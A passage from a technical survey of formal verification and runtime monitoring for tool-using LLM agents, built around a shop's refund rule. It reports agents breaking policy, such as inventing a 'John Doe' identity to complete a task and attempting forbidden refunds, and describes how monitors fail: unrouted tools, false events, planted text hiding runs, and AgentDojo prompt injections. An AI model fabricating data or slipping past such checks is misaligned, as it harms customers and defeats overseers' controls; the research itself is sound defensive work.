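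Some abstractions add runs that the real system can't produce. If the model leaves out the amount, it may contain a path that takes the "above 200" branch at one step and the "below 200" branch at the next. The checker may then report a violation that could never happen. *Agentproof* has this weakness because it treats every branch as possible. A proof is still sound because it covers every real run, but a developer may have to dismiss false alarms. *Agentproof* doesn't measure how many.

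More dangerous abstractions leave out events that matter. In *Agents as Software*, Barke and Murali (2026) imagine an email agent whose model contains only read and send events. The rule lets the agent reply to a message it has read, provided the sender's address accepts replies. An agent that reads the email, leaks a password and then sends the reply still satisfies the rule, because the leak isn't in the model. One defence is to forbid every action that the model doesn't list.

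Even when a log records the right events, whether a run obeys a rule can depend on when the log records them. In another of their examples, no agent may acquire a resource twice without a release in between, and an agent hands a resource it holds to a sub-agent. The run obeys the rule if the log records the first agent's release before the sub-agent starts, but breaks it if the log records the release after the sub-agent finishes. A proof about the log therefore means little until someone defines exactly how real events become logged ones.

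The two-state refund model also doesn't rule out the error described earlier, in which the agent verifies Anna but refunds Ben's order. Tracking separately whether each of 1,000 customers has passed the check would require 2^1000 states. It is better to pick one order, without specifying which, and track only whether its owner has passed the check, which requires just two states. If the gate's code treats all orders alike, a proof for the unspecified order covers every order.

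Theorem provers suit this kind of argument. For example, the Lean proofs of Shivakumar and colleagues cover message contents that nobody has listed. The rules can also be short. *LEANGUARD* (2026) expresses the enforceable parts of three customer-service policies as 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean.

### Putting numbers on the choices

Suppose the shop has no gate, and the agent issues a refund without verification in 1% of conversations. The shop should then expect ten breaches in 1,000 conversations. If the conversations are independent, the chance of no breach in those 1,000 is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. For a 95% chance of no breach, the breach rate would have to fall to about one in 20,000 conversations.

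The 1% may itself result from several steps, and probabilistic model checking calculates how their probabilities combine. A Markov decision process is a transition system that gives probabilities for what follows each action but leaves the choice of action open. If it isn't known how actions will be chosen, the checker can calculate the worst case over all possible ways of choosing. In the shop without a gate, the worst-case probability of a breach is 1, because one possible choice is to refund immediately. To get a more useful figure, the engineer also has to state how likely the language model is to choose each action. This turns the decision process into a Markov chain, in which chance alone determines every step.

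Suppose that whenever the customer is still unverified, the agent refunds anyway with probability 0.008 and otherwise runs the identity check. The check succeeds 80% of the time, and a customer who fails it always tries again. Let x be the probability that the conversation ends in a breach. Either the breach happens now, or the agent runs the check, the check fails and the conversation is back where it started:

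x = 0.008 + 0.992 × 0.2 × x

Solving this gives x = 0.008 / 0.8016, or about 0.01. If the identity service's success rate falls to 40%, x rises to about 0.02. The breach rate doubles even though the language model's behaviour hasn't changed. Testing the agent with the old identity service would not have revealed this.

Real models have many of these equations, and tools such as PRISM and Storm solve them automatically. The rule being checked might be that the probability of ever reaching a breach is at most 0.001. Engineers write it in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which adds probability limits to temporal logic.

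The calculation is exact, but the 0.008 and the 80% have to be measured by running the agent. In Rabanser and colleagues' customer service example, a judge flags an agent that opens an account on the basis of a name alone, skips a required security question or accepts weak identification. For the refund model, an engineer would need to count only the cases where the agent refunds an unverified customer. The engineer would also need to check whether 0.008 stays the same from one attempt to the next, because an agent may well be more likely to give in to a customer who has failed twice and is getting angry.

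The independence of breaches is also an assumption. If an outage causes most of them in a single afternoon, the long-run average may still be ten per thousand conversations, but a given thousand is more likely to contain none.

Two lines of work try to get the language model's probabilities or choices without estimating them from sample runs. In one, *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) describes each state to a language model in words, reads an action from its answer, and builds only the part of the decision process that these actions reach. The model checker Storm then checks the result against a PCTL rule. "Memoryless" means that the choice depends only on the current state, so the method suits a board game better than handling a complaint, where the agent's next move depends on everything the customer has typed.

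*BEAVER* (2025) aims to compute the probability that a model's output satisfies a property, taking into account all possible outputs, including rare ones that sampling would miss. It applies to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Even if this calculation replaces sampling the model's answers, the shop still needs an operational profile.

### Lean4Agent and AgentVerify

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) assumes a language model that is competent at each individual step, rather than an unknown chooser. It examines whether a workflow's steps would fit together if the model could carry out each one.

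Their first layer of checks tests, without involving the language model, that every step is reachable, for example, and that no step reads a variable which nothing has written. In the second layer, each step has preconditions, which must be true before it starts, and postconditions, which it should make true. Lean then checks that earlier steps establish everything each later step needs. This check assumes that if a step's preconditions hold, the language model can produce a result that satisfies its postconditions, an assumption the researchers call LLMExec. A third layer examines finished runs to see whether the assumption held, partly by using a language model as a judge.

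One fault they found shows the kind of problem the second layer can detect. In a workflow for repairing software, every step ran without access to the earlier conversation, but a later step, meant to verify the repair, relied on evidence from the step that made it. Each instruction looks sensible by itself, but the verifying step can't see the evidence it is supposed to check.

Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 generate workflows along with their pre- and postconditions. For each of two benchmarks, they randomly selected three workflows that passed the second layer and three that failed, and ran them with five language models. On 50 hard software problems from SWE-bench Verified, the passing workflows solved 58.3% on average and the failing ones 43.5%. On 100 multiple-choice questions about AI research papers, the passing workflows averaged 36.6% and the failing ones 27.5%.

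The check picks out better workflows, but the comparison doesn't establish that passing it makes a workflow better. Passing workflows also tended to have more precise variables and better retry loops, and with three workflows in each group, one unusually good or bad one could change the result a lot. Part of what the check measures is closer to good design than to logical consistency. In the research-paper task, 21 of 40 workflows failed, but only 8 still failed when the researchers removed the rules about how information flows through the whole graph, such as a requirement to judge all the answer choices together. The proof covers the plan but not LLMExec, which can fail, and a workflow with a complete proof left more than four in ten software problems unsolved.

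AgentVerify also treats the language model's choices as unknown. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes how the system expresses safety rules in temporal logic and checks them on a finite-state machine. The machine is defined by the orchestration layer, the code that connects the model to its tools. The rules come from 23 templates covering memory, tool calls, external skills and human confirmation. A typical rule requires approval before any high-risk call.

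The part of AgentVerify that performed best in tests checked the record of a single finished run against the rules, which is more modest than this design suggests. Its developers tested it on 15 artificial scenarios and reported 86.7% accuracy at detecting violations. Simple conditions attached to each action, which ignored the order of events, reached 80.0%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Dantas and colleagues rate the study at high risk of bias.

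An accuracy of 86.7% is also odd for a formal method, because a sound checker with the right rule and a faithful record wouldn't make these errors. They must come from the rules, the translation of events into states, or the software.

### When the chooser was a program

Verification of agents is older than language models. In belief-desire-intention agents, programmers wrote down the agent's beliefs, goals and plans. For example, one plan might be to call the refund tool if the goal is to refund an order and the agent believes the customer is verified. The code that chose the agent's actions was itself a readable program, so a model checker could work through its decisions for every combination of incoming facts the formal model allowed.

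That let the checker prove what the agent would do as well as what the software permitted. If the plan above always takes priority, an agent with that goal and that belief will call the refund tool, so a version of "eventually" can be proved, provided the tools respond. Researchers could also ask what an agent knew when it acted, since its beliefs were symbols in a list. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* traces AgentVerify to related work on systems of several agents, including the model checker MCMAS, which handles rules about knowledge as well as time. Researchers there also had trouble with state explosion and with describing the world outside the agent, but they didn't have to treat the agent's own decisions as unknown. A language model has no list of plans to read, so proofs now cover the code around it instead.

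## What does checking each action during a run guarantee?

A runtime monitor checks one proposed tool call at a time, after the language model has chosen it and before the tool carries it out. The monitor doesn't need a list of the agent's plans or a graph of its workflow, so it suits agents that make up their plans as they go. Nobody can check such agents in advance as a finite graph.

### A refund conversation, call by call

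Suppose the shop tightens its rule so that the agent may refund an order only after the order's owner has passed an identity check. The monitor starts the conversation with an empty list and adds the name of each customer who passes a check.

| Step | Proposed call | Verified so far | Verdict | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up order 1001 | Nobody | Allow | The tool returns the order, which belongs to Anna |
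| 2 | Refund order 1001 | Nobody | Block | The tool never runs, and the model receives an error message |
| 3 | Check identity | Nobody | Allow | The check fails |
| 4 | Check identity | Nobody | Allow | The check succeeds for Anna |
| 5 | Refund order 1001 | Anna | Allow | Anna gets her money |
| 6 | Refund order 1002 | Anna | Block | The tool never runs, because the order belongs to Ben |

At each step, the software turns the model's output into an event, here the tool's name and its arguments. The monitor checks whether the run would still obey the rule with this event added, and returns a verdict. If the verdict is "allow", the software executes the call and reports the result to the monitor, which updates its stored state. At step 3, the update has to wait for the result because the identity check may fail.

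A small state machine is enough to check many rules, and *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* compiles each rule into one before the run starts, so the monitor doesn't have to reread the whole conversation at every step. The check uses no language model, so the same record always produces the same verdict. The developers also report delays per call orders of magnitude shorter than those of the guardrails they compared the monitor with.

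The refund at step 5 goes through even though the agent tried to break the rule at step 2. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, explains how a monitor can wrongly block such a refund. If the monitor checks the rule "nobody ever requests a refund before a check" against all attempts, the rule fails at step 2 and stays failed whatever happens later. A gate that blocks whenever the rule has failed would then refuse every later call, including Anna's legitimate refund. The gate should instead check whether the pending call would break the rule, given the calls that took effect. The blocked attempt can stay in a log for auditors.

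### What the guarantee depends on

Ferrando proves that, under certain conditions, no completed sequence of actions breaks the rule. The proof starts with an empty run, which obeys the rule. A blocked call changes nothing, and the software releases a call only if the run would still obey the rule with that call added. The run therefore obeys the rule after every step, however long it lasts and whichever language model chooses the calls. State explosion doesn't arise in the same way, because the monitor follows one run instead of searching all possible runs.

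The guarantee requires every relevant action to pass through the monitor. It fails if the monitor covers only the refund tool but the agent can also trigger a payment through the general order-editing tool. It also fails if the software reports an action instead of holding it until the verdict arrives. A log entry that arrives after the payment can trigger an alarm or a reversal but can't prevent the payment.

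The monitor also has to check each call against an accurate history of earlier calls. Suppose the rule allows one refund per order and the agent sends two for the same order at once. The monitor may compare each with a history that contains no refund, and allow both. The software can avoid this by finishing one check and its action before starting the next. Kamath and colleagues make a related assumption, that no other process changes the shop's data while their monitor is working.

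If the monitor crashes or takes too long, the software must withhold the call. Some operators may prefer to let calls through so that the shop keeps running, but they then lose the guarantee.

Events must also be true. A language model's statement that a manager has approved a refund isn't evidence of approval, so the approval event has to come from the system where the manager approves it. Events must also contain enough detail. If an event records only that some identity check succeeded, the monitor can't distinguish Anna's request to refund her own order from her request to refund Ben's. Ferrando shows that no monitor with only this information can be right in both cases. The monitor could block both requests, which would protect Ben but deny Anna a refund she is entitled to.

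Finally, the rule must be a safety property like the refund rule, so that a finite run can break it.

### Why blocking can't make a refund arrive

A rule that every valid refund claim is eventually paid is a liveness property. No single call breaks it, so the monitor has no call to block. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* treats such a duty as pending during the session and records a failure only if the session ends without the required response, when it is too late to block anything. In 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider analysed how a monitor can enforce a safety property by halting a run at the first forbidden action, and the contract system builds on that work.

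A monitor could stop the agent from ending the conversation while a refund is outstanding, but the agent could then keep chatting forever. A deadline turns the duty to refund into a safety property, because the duty then fails at a definite moment. However, a refund due by Friday becomes overdue because time passes, which a monitor can't block. Something has to issue the refund, such as ordinary code that can take over once the customer qualifies.

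### How Agent-C steers the model to a permitted call

Agent-C, which Kamath and colleagues released in December 2025, combines a monitor with control over how the language model generates its output. When the model generates a forbidden call, Agent-C discards it and has the model try again.

Its rule language has five basic forms:

- Before: whenever one call happens, another must have happened earlier.
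- After: whenever one call happens, another must follow.
- Seq: two calls must both occur, in a given order.
- Forall: every call to a tool must meet a condition.
- Exists: at least one call to a tool must meet a condition.

The conditions can refer to a call's arguments, the results of earlier calls, and data held by the tools. Checking a rule such as "refund only to the original payment method or a gift card" can require the tools' data, because the conversation may never mention how the customer paid. The tools' developers supply small functions that look up this data without changing it. In the case where Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted a forbidden refund to PayPal, the agent with Agent-C refused and passed the customer to a human.

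Agent-C translates each rule into first-order logic, which can make statements about all steps or some step of a run. The shop's tightened refund rule would become:

∀t ( tool(t) = refund → ∃s ( s < t ∧ tool(s) = verify ∧ output(s) = owner(order(t)) ) )

In words, every refund at step t follows an earlier step s at which an identity check returned the owner of that order. Agent-C also records the run as logical facts. If the agent looks up an order and then proposes a refund, the facts are tool(0) = look up and tool(1) = refund.

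The Z3 solver then checks whether any continuation of the run is consistent with both the facts and the rule. Here the rule requires an identity check before step 1, but the only earlier step is a look-up. The facts contradict the rule, so Agent-C discards the refund. Agent-C releases a call only if the solver confirms that the facts and the rule are consistent, so it also discards the call if the solver stops without an answer.

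Agent-C accounts for how a run could continue because a rule can be unfulfilled for a while without being broken. For example, a rule that every opened file must be closed is unfulfilled from when the agent opens a file until it closes it. When the model tries to finish, Agent-C adds an end marker to the record and runs the solver again. If a file is still open, the run ends with an error status. Kamath and colleagues prove that every run that ends without this status complies with the specification. Their proof doesn't cover runs that end with an error, so Agent-C can't force the agent to fulfil a duty either.

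How the model retries a rejected call depends on Agent-C's access to the model's internals. With an open-weight model, Agent-C can delete the call, make the same choice less likely, and let the model continue from that point. Commercial providers don't expose the probabilities their models assign to every possible next token, so for those models Agent-C sends the whole prompt again and checks the new answer. If every permitted attempt fails, Agent-C adds an error message to the conversation and the model continues from there.

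Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. They also wrote 34 adversarial tasks, 17 for each setting, in which a simulated customer tries to get the agent to do something the policy forbids, such as cancelling someone else's order. They report that every agent with Agent-C conformed to the policy 100% of the time and never caused harm. Without a guardrail, conformance was 77.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 83.7% for GPT-5, and 37.8% on average for the open-weight models.

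If the score uses the same rules that the monitor enforces, a sound monitor reaches 100% by construction, and anything less would point to a bug. The result also depends on the events reported to the monitor being true. For example, the researchers gave the agent a tool named action_confirmed. If the language model decides when to call it, the call is the monitor's only evidence that the customer agreed.

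The effect on utility is more informative, because a monitor could reach 100% conformance by blocking every action. Kamath and colleagues define utility as the share of tasks the agent completes successfully while complying with the policy. It rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. For the open-weight model Qwen3-32B on the retail tasks, it rose from 25.5% to 53.3%. Dantas and colleagues list Agent-C's overhead as not quantified, so it isn't clear how much time or money these gains required.

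### Rules about single actions and rules about history

AgentSpec, another rule language for agents published in 2025, uses simpler rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to test and a response, such as blocking the action or logging it. Dantas and colleagues report that AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by agents that run code, eliminated all hazardous actions by agents in physical settings, and achieved full compliance in autonomous driving. Each rule took milliseconds to evaluate. The review compares the overhead of six enforcement systems but gives a figure in units of time only for AgentSpec.

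In Kamath and colleagues' tests, AgentSpec raised the average conformance of open-weight models from 37.8% to 82.3%. They attribute its limits partly to its rule language, which can't express conditions on the data that tools hold. The comparison isn't independent, because they wrote the AgentSpec rules and AgentSpec competes with their own system.

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (October 2026), Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues tested a more expressive logic, metric first-order temporal logic, which can refer to particular orders or payees and set time limits. They replayed other researchers' published recordings from three benchmarks, mainly AgentDojo and STAC. AgentDojo tests whether instructions planted in emails or web pages can steer an agent into a harmful action. STAC contains 483 chains of calls that look harmless one at a time but end in harm.

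The researchers wrote five general rules, each requiring approval, consent or confirmation before one type of risky action: deleting something, disabling a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or setting. On AgentDojo's recordings of GPT-4o, the rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) and 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). On STAC, they flagged the harmful final action in 347 chains (71.8%).

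These figures are weak evidence about temporal rules, because the AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals. A rule requiring approval before each payment therefore flags every payment, and Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have produced the same verdicts. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, where ordinary customers also move money, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. Three monitoring programs, one with a formally verified core, flagged the same 347 STAC chains. The programs evidently applied the rules correctly, but this doesn't make the rules better at distinguishing attacks from ordinary work.

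The recordings also show that false events can easily enter a monitor. The software that translated tool names into events treated the letters "ack" as a sign of approval, so it matched unrelated tools in the Slack tasks. After the researchers fixed this and a similar error, detection on AgentDojo rose from 61.6% to 70.1%. They also tried rules about where a value, such as a payee, came from. These rules separated attacks from harmless runs better, but an attacker could defeat a simple version by planting one line of text, which hid 94–99% of the runs that version would otherwise have flagged. Tying the value to the particular look-up that produced it stopped this attack without reducing detection or adding false alarms.

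Detection has to come early enough to be useful. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7% it fired at that call. A monitor could have intervened in either case, but nobody can tell from a recording what the agent would have done after the intervention.

### Counting tasks completed safely

The safe success rate measures whether an agent still gets its work done within the rules. For n tasks, let Rᵢ be 1 if the agent completes task i correctly and 0 otherwise. Let Vᵢ be 1 if it breaks the safety rule at any step of that task and 0 otherwise. Then:

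safe success rate = (1/n) × Σ Rᵢ(1 − Vᵢ)

If the shop's agent completes seven of ten tasks correctly but breaks a rule in three of those seven, its overall success rate is 70%, its safe success rate is 40%, and its unsafe success rate is 30%. Separate success and violation rates aren't enough to calculate the safe success rate. An agent that completes 70% of its tasks and breaks a rule in 50% of them could have a safe success rate anywhere from 20% to 50%, depending on how many of the tasks it completes also involve a violation.

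A monitor that blocks only true violations can't directly lower the rate of safe successes. A run that would have been a safe success contains no violation, so the monitor blocks nothing. A run that would have contained a violation would have scored zero anyway, so blocking the violation can't lower the score and might let the agent finish the task properly. The rate can fall only if the monitor blocks permitted actions or has side effects, such as extra messages that confuse the model or use up its limited turns.

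### The verifier tax

The results in *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) appear much worse for runtime checks. The paper reports that a verifier can intercept up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but that the safe success rate stays below 5% in most settings. The "verifier tax" is the extra conversation and computation that checking requires.

They used the same τ-bench tasks as Kamath and colleagues, 50 airline and 115 retail, with two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. They compared three designs. In the simplest, the model calls tools directly. The second adds a planner and a verifier, and the third also includes the policy rules in the verifier's prompt. One language model plays every role. They ran each combination of model and design three times on every task, for a total of 2,970 runs.

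The verifier is therefore a prompted language model, not a formal monitor, and it has no soundness guarantee. When it rejects a call, the agent receives the reason and may revise the call. If the third attempt also fails, the software accepts it anyway so that the conversation can continue. This breaks the condition that a rejection must stop the action, but it happened in only 28 of the 1,980 runs with a verifier, and only one of those runs then succeeded.

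The 94% figure is for GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks, where the verifier intercepted 94.1% of non-compliant proposals. Success rates with and without the policy verifier were as follows, in percent.

| Model and tasks | Overall success, no verifier | Overall success, policy verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Safe success, policy verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 23.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
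| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 | 21.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 25.3 | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

Safe success was below 3% without a verifier, and adding one didn't lower it in any of the four settings. The experiment shows only that a verifier did little to help two weak agents. GLM-4-9B completed about one in twenty retail tasks, safely or not, so even a perfect monitor would have had few successes to make safe.

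Most violations involved invented data. In one retail run without a verifier, a simulated customer wanted to change a delivery address but hesitated to share personal details. The agent searched for a "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, the tool returned an account, and the agent completed the task. An audit script found violations of this type in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs.

That is hard to reconcile with a verifier that catches 94% of non-compliant proposals, unless that figure excludes most of the invented identifiers. The verifier's instructions support that explanation. They require it to approve every tool that searches for a customer, so it would approve the call in which the agent invents an identity. Sah and colleagues also count only three safety rejections for this model on the retail tasks.

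Agents with a planner and a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the simplest design. Runs with only rejections succeeded slightly less often than runs with no rejections and no tool errors (18.7% versus 21.3%). Runs with both rejections and tool errors succeeded only 7.7% of the time.

Some agents recovered properly after being blocked. In one airline run, a customer claimed to have booked ten hours earlier and demanded a full refund, but the database showed an older booking that didn't qualify. The verifier blocked the refund. The agent then explained the policy, held to it when the customer insisted, and handed the conversation to a human, which was the correct outcome.

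### Why Agent-C did better

The two studies used the same tasks but different models, and the models explain much of the difference. Without any guardrail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.8% of tasks while complying with Kamath and colleagues' policy, whereas the smaller models in the verifier-tax study managed at most 2.6% under the stricter audit. Agent-C added 3.4 percentage points for Claude and 4.5 for GPT-5, and the policy verifier added between 0 and 4 points.

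In both studies, agents often failed to complete the task even when a violation was prevented. Agent-C raised Claude's conformance by 22.6 points but its utility by only 3.4. If both figures count whole runs, most of the runs that Agent-C brought within the rules apparently still failed at the task. The exception is Qwen3-32B, whose utility on the retail tasks more than doubled.

The rules differ too. Agent-C's rule for looking up an order requires the identity check to return that order's owner. An agent that invents the name "John Doe" could therefore look up only John Doe's orders, but a run in which it did so would comply with the rule. The audit by Sah and colleagues would count any invented identifier as a violation. Similar behaviour can therefore score 100% under one set of rules and near zero under the other.

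Dantas and colleagues credit Agent-C's gain in utility to its search for a permitted alternative after a block, but the agents in the verifier-tax study could also revise a rejected call, so the two differ less clearly on this point than it seems. With open-weight models, Agent-C can return to the point where the call began and make the same mistake less likely, while with Claude and GPT-5 it only asks the model again. Even if it finds no permitted call, Agent-C never lets the forbidden one through.

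The quality of the check probably matters more. Kamath and colleagues also tested DynaGuard, the language-model guardrail that failed to protect Sofia Li's order details. With Qwen3-32B on the retail tasks, DynaGuard cut utility from 25.5% to 9.6%, while Agent-C raised it to 53.3%. A monitor that blocks only true violations can't directly lower utility, so DynaGuard must have blocked permitted actions or otherwise disrupted the agent. This is better evidence that a guardrail can reduce safe success than anything in the verifier-tax study, though it covers only one model and one set of tasks.

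Agents can often recover from a refused action in other settings too. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that tests each proposed action on a copy of the simulated world before allowing it. In simulated missions such as casualty evacuation, the planner reached a forbidden state in most missions without the monitor and in none with it. Four in five of the missions with a refused action still ended in a compliant outcome.

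### How strong the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues searched six databases in May 2026, screened 71 records and kept 38 studies. They rated nine principal claims with GRADE, which medical researchers use to judge how far they can trust a body of evidence. Each claim starts at High and drops one level for each of these problems in its evidence: weaknesses in the studies, conflicting results, test conditions unlike real use, and too little data. At Very Low, the lowest level, the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one.

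Seven of the nine claims were rated Very Low, including the 100% conformance of runtime enforcement and the verifier tax. The other two were rated Moderate: that no tested agent scored above 60% on a broad safety benchmark, and that language models usually write well-formed temporal logic, though the formulas may not capture the intended rule. The scale is generous, because GRADE's own guidelines start observational studies at Low.

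The review has weaknesses of its own. One person did the original screening. Three of the researchers repeated the search in September 2026 and agreed well about which papers to include, but the new search found only 13 of the original 38 studies. It also found 11 others that all three would have included, 10 of which were available when the first search was done.

The review also overstates its source's findings on the verifier tax. It states that "Enforcement reduces SSR" (safe success rate), but the original results show no such fall. It also says that agents invent identifiers to get around a block, but the "John Doe" example comes from a run with nothing to block the agent. Dantas and colleagues do say that nobody has independently replicated the finding.

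The Very Low grade applies to the measured 100% conformance, not to the mathematical proof behind Agent-C, which holds for any agent and any number of conversations that meet its conditions. Tests in a simulated shop and airline can't show whether another business's rules match its intentions, or whether its tools report events accurately.

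## Can the rules and the model of the world be written down correctly?

Proofs and monitors both need a formal rule, a way to decide when the statements in it are true, and a description of the systems around the agent. People have to supply all three, and a mistake in any of them can make a valid proof misleading.

The formal rule may differ from the intended one. The τ-bench retail policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Kamath and colleagues write this as a formula that accepts any payment method whose identifier contains the text "gift_card". They call the formula a faithful translation, but it omits the word "existing", so it also accepts a gift card that isn't in the customer's account, though the refund tool might reject such a card. Their example rule for order look-ups is too strict. The policy lets customers identify themselves by email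 address or by name and postcode, but the rule recognises only the email check, so on its own it would block a customer who gave a name and postcode.

The rule may also be right but rely on a fact that the software gets wrong. Suppose the shop treats anyone who can give an order number as verified. A stranger who finds the number on a discarded parcel label can then claim Anna's refund without violating G(refund → O verified).

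Finally, the shop's systems may behave differently from the model. Suppose that in the model, no money moves when a refund call fails. The real payment service pays Anna, but its confirmation never arrives, so the software records a failure and the agent tries again. Anna receives two refunds, although in the model no order is ever refunded twice.

### Translating English into a formal language

Businesses write their policies in English, and few of their staff know temporal logic, so researchers have tried using language models to translate the policies into it. Dantas and colleagues call specification the field's bottleneck. Their main evidence is that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations on one benchmark had the right meaning.

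These figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which used the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a language for planning software. A PDDL domain file defines the possible actions, and a problem file describes a starting situation and a goal. The language model received the domain file and an English description, and had to write the problem file. The tasks came from three toy worlds in which robots stack blocks, carry balls between rooms or paint floor tiles.

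A file is syntactically correct if a parser can read it, and semantically correct if it describes the same problem as the English text. Suppose the goal in the text is to have block A on top of block B, but the model writes B on top of A. The file still parses, and the planning software finds a valid plan for the wrong goal. To catch such errors, Zuo and colleagues converted each file and a reference answer into graphs, filled in any goal facts left implicit, and tested whether the graphs matched.

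GPT-4o wrote files with no examples or extra training. A parser could read 96.1% of them and 94.4% described a solvable problem, but only 24.8% were correct. About seven in ten therefore described a solvable problem that wasn't the one in the text. Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model, scored 34.2% after the researchers trained it on the task.

Many of these errors came from the models adding object types, which the benchmark's block and ball worlds don't use, rather than from misreading the English. Accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored this mistake. None of the tasks involved a safety rule, so the figures are only indirect evidence about translating a refund policy.

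### What newer models changed

In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested three later models on about 60 problems from the same benchmark. Each model had up to three attempts, with feedback from a parser, a planner and a language-model critic. The table gives the percentage of files with the right meaning.

| Model | First attempt, no example in prompt | After feedback | First attempt, one example in prompt | After feedback |
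|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.3 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 41.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2 | 93.2 | 96.6 | 98.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.7 | 100 | 98.3 | 100 |

The 2024 figures are therefore out of date, even for the task that produced them. The improvement comes mostly from the models, since the two stronger ones were already above 90% on their first attempt. But the benchmark has been public since 2024, so the models may have seen it in training. The sample is also small. If the problems are independent draws, even 60 correct out of 60 is compatible with an error rate of almost 5%.

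Rosa and colleagues also tested a version of PDDL that can express durations and quantities, which a shop's deadlines and spending limits would need. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 reproduced the reference file in only 7% to 25% of cases, although at least 93% of their files passed the automatic checks. Requiring an exact match is strict, because a different but equally good file counts as a failure. On another set of problems, adding a single example to the prompt raised GPT-5.5's exact matches from 67% to 98%, which suggests that many of its earlier misses were differences in convention. Nobody knows how many of the files with durations and quantities had the wrong meaning.

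A second language model, used as a critic, can't reliably check whether the rules and the model of the world have been written down correctly. When the researchers checked 24 of the critic's verdicts by hand, they agreed with 13. The critic had accepted 12 files, three of which were wrong, and rejected 12, eight of which were right.

Results for temporal logic vary widely. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports that its system got the meaning right in 27.8% of cases where the translation depended on context. It did better than the 2024 models GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of the system's formulas, 86.2% passed every automatic check (they were readable, possible to satisfy and not trivially true), so at least 58% of all its formulas passed with the wrong meaning.

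Current models did much better in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), where most requirements came out perfect or nearly so. One persistent error was an "if … then" written backwards. For the refund rule, this would give:

G(O verified → refund)

This formula allows refunds to unverified customers and requires every step to be a refund once a check has succeeded. One test conversation would be enough to find the mistake, because the formula fails as soon as Anna passes her identity check.

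*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) found that translation success fell as formulas grew larger and nested more conditions about time. The length of the English text had a less consistent effect, so it is a poor guide to how hard the text is to translate.

Error rates also depend on how researchers score the answers. Two formulas may use different names for the same fact, such as "refund" and "money returned", and no program can compare them until the names are matched. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) gives this as a reason to use a language model as the judge. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) objects to the common practice of counting only exact matches with one annotator's rules, and instead compares each rule with the original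 sentence.

*Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviewed 34 studies published up to April 2026 and found that language models generally handle syntax well but struggle with meaning, though some of those studies used GPT-4o. Dantas and colleagues found no study with an error rate in meaning below 10% for open-ended tasks. The near-perfect PDDL scores come from toy worlds with a fixed vocabulary, so they don't contradict this.

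### Short rules that people can check

Many useful rules are short. *ActPlane* (2026) describes a system that enforces rules for agents through the operating system. Its developers identified 607 policies that an operating system can enforce and had a language model translate them. All 607 translations compiled, and only two needed a second attempt. About three-quarters had at most two clauses, although 28% of the policies involved the order of events. Compiling shows only that a rule is well formed, so the developers also had two language-model agents cross-check every policy and had people review 100.

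Even a short rule can be ambiguous. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) gives the example of a car that should "close all windows if they are open more than 20%" when the air conditioning goes on. If the four windows are open by 25%, 100%, 0% and 10%, the system closes the first two. But the rule could also mean that if any window is open more than 20%, they should all be closed, including the one at 10%. A person who sees this example can say which reading is right without knowing any logic.

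A program can't determine on its own whether a formal rule matches the text it came from. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that the two would have to give the same decision in every situation the system can reach, and that nobody can check this directly because the text is ambiguous. Dantas and colleagues describe one tool, NL2Spec, that asks the user when a requirement is unclear.

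Other tools reduce how much people have to check. In the access-control system, the language model only fills in a small template, and an ordinary compiler turns the template into a policy. *interwhen* (2026) has a language model write a specification, a program that checks it, and a Lean proof that the two agree. A person then only has to confirm that the specification matches the written policy and that its rules don't conflict.

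Reviewers also have to look for missing rules. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) distinguishes coverage (every relevant requirement has a formal rule) from faithfulness (the source text justifies every rule). The gift-card formula covers its requirement but isn't quite faithful to it. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) reports that on MedAgentBench, a benchmark for medical agents, its automatically written rules covered substantially more of the policy text than earlier hand-written ones, though this doesn't show that each rule is right.

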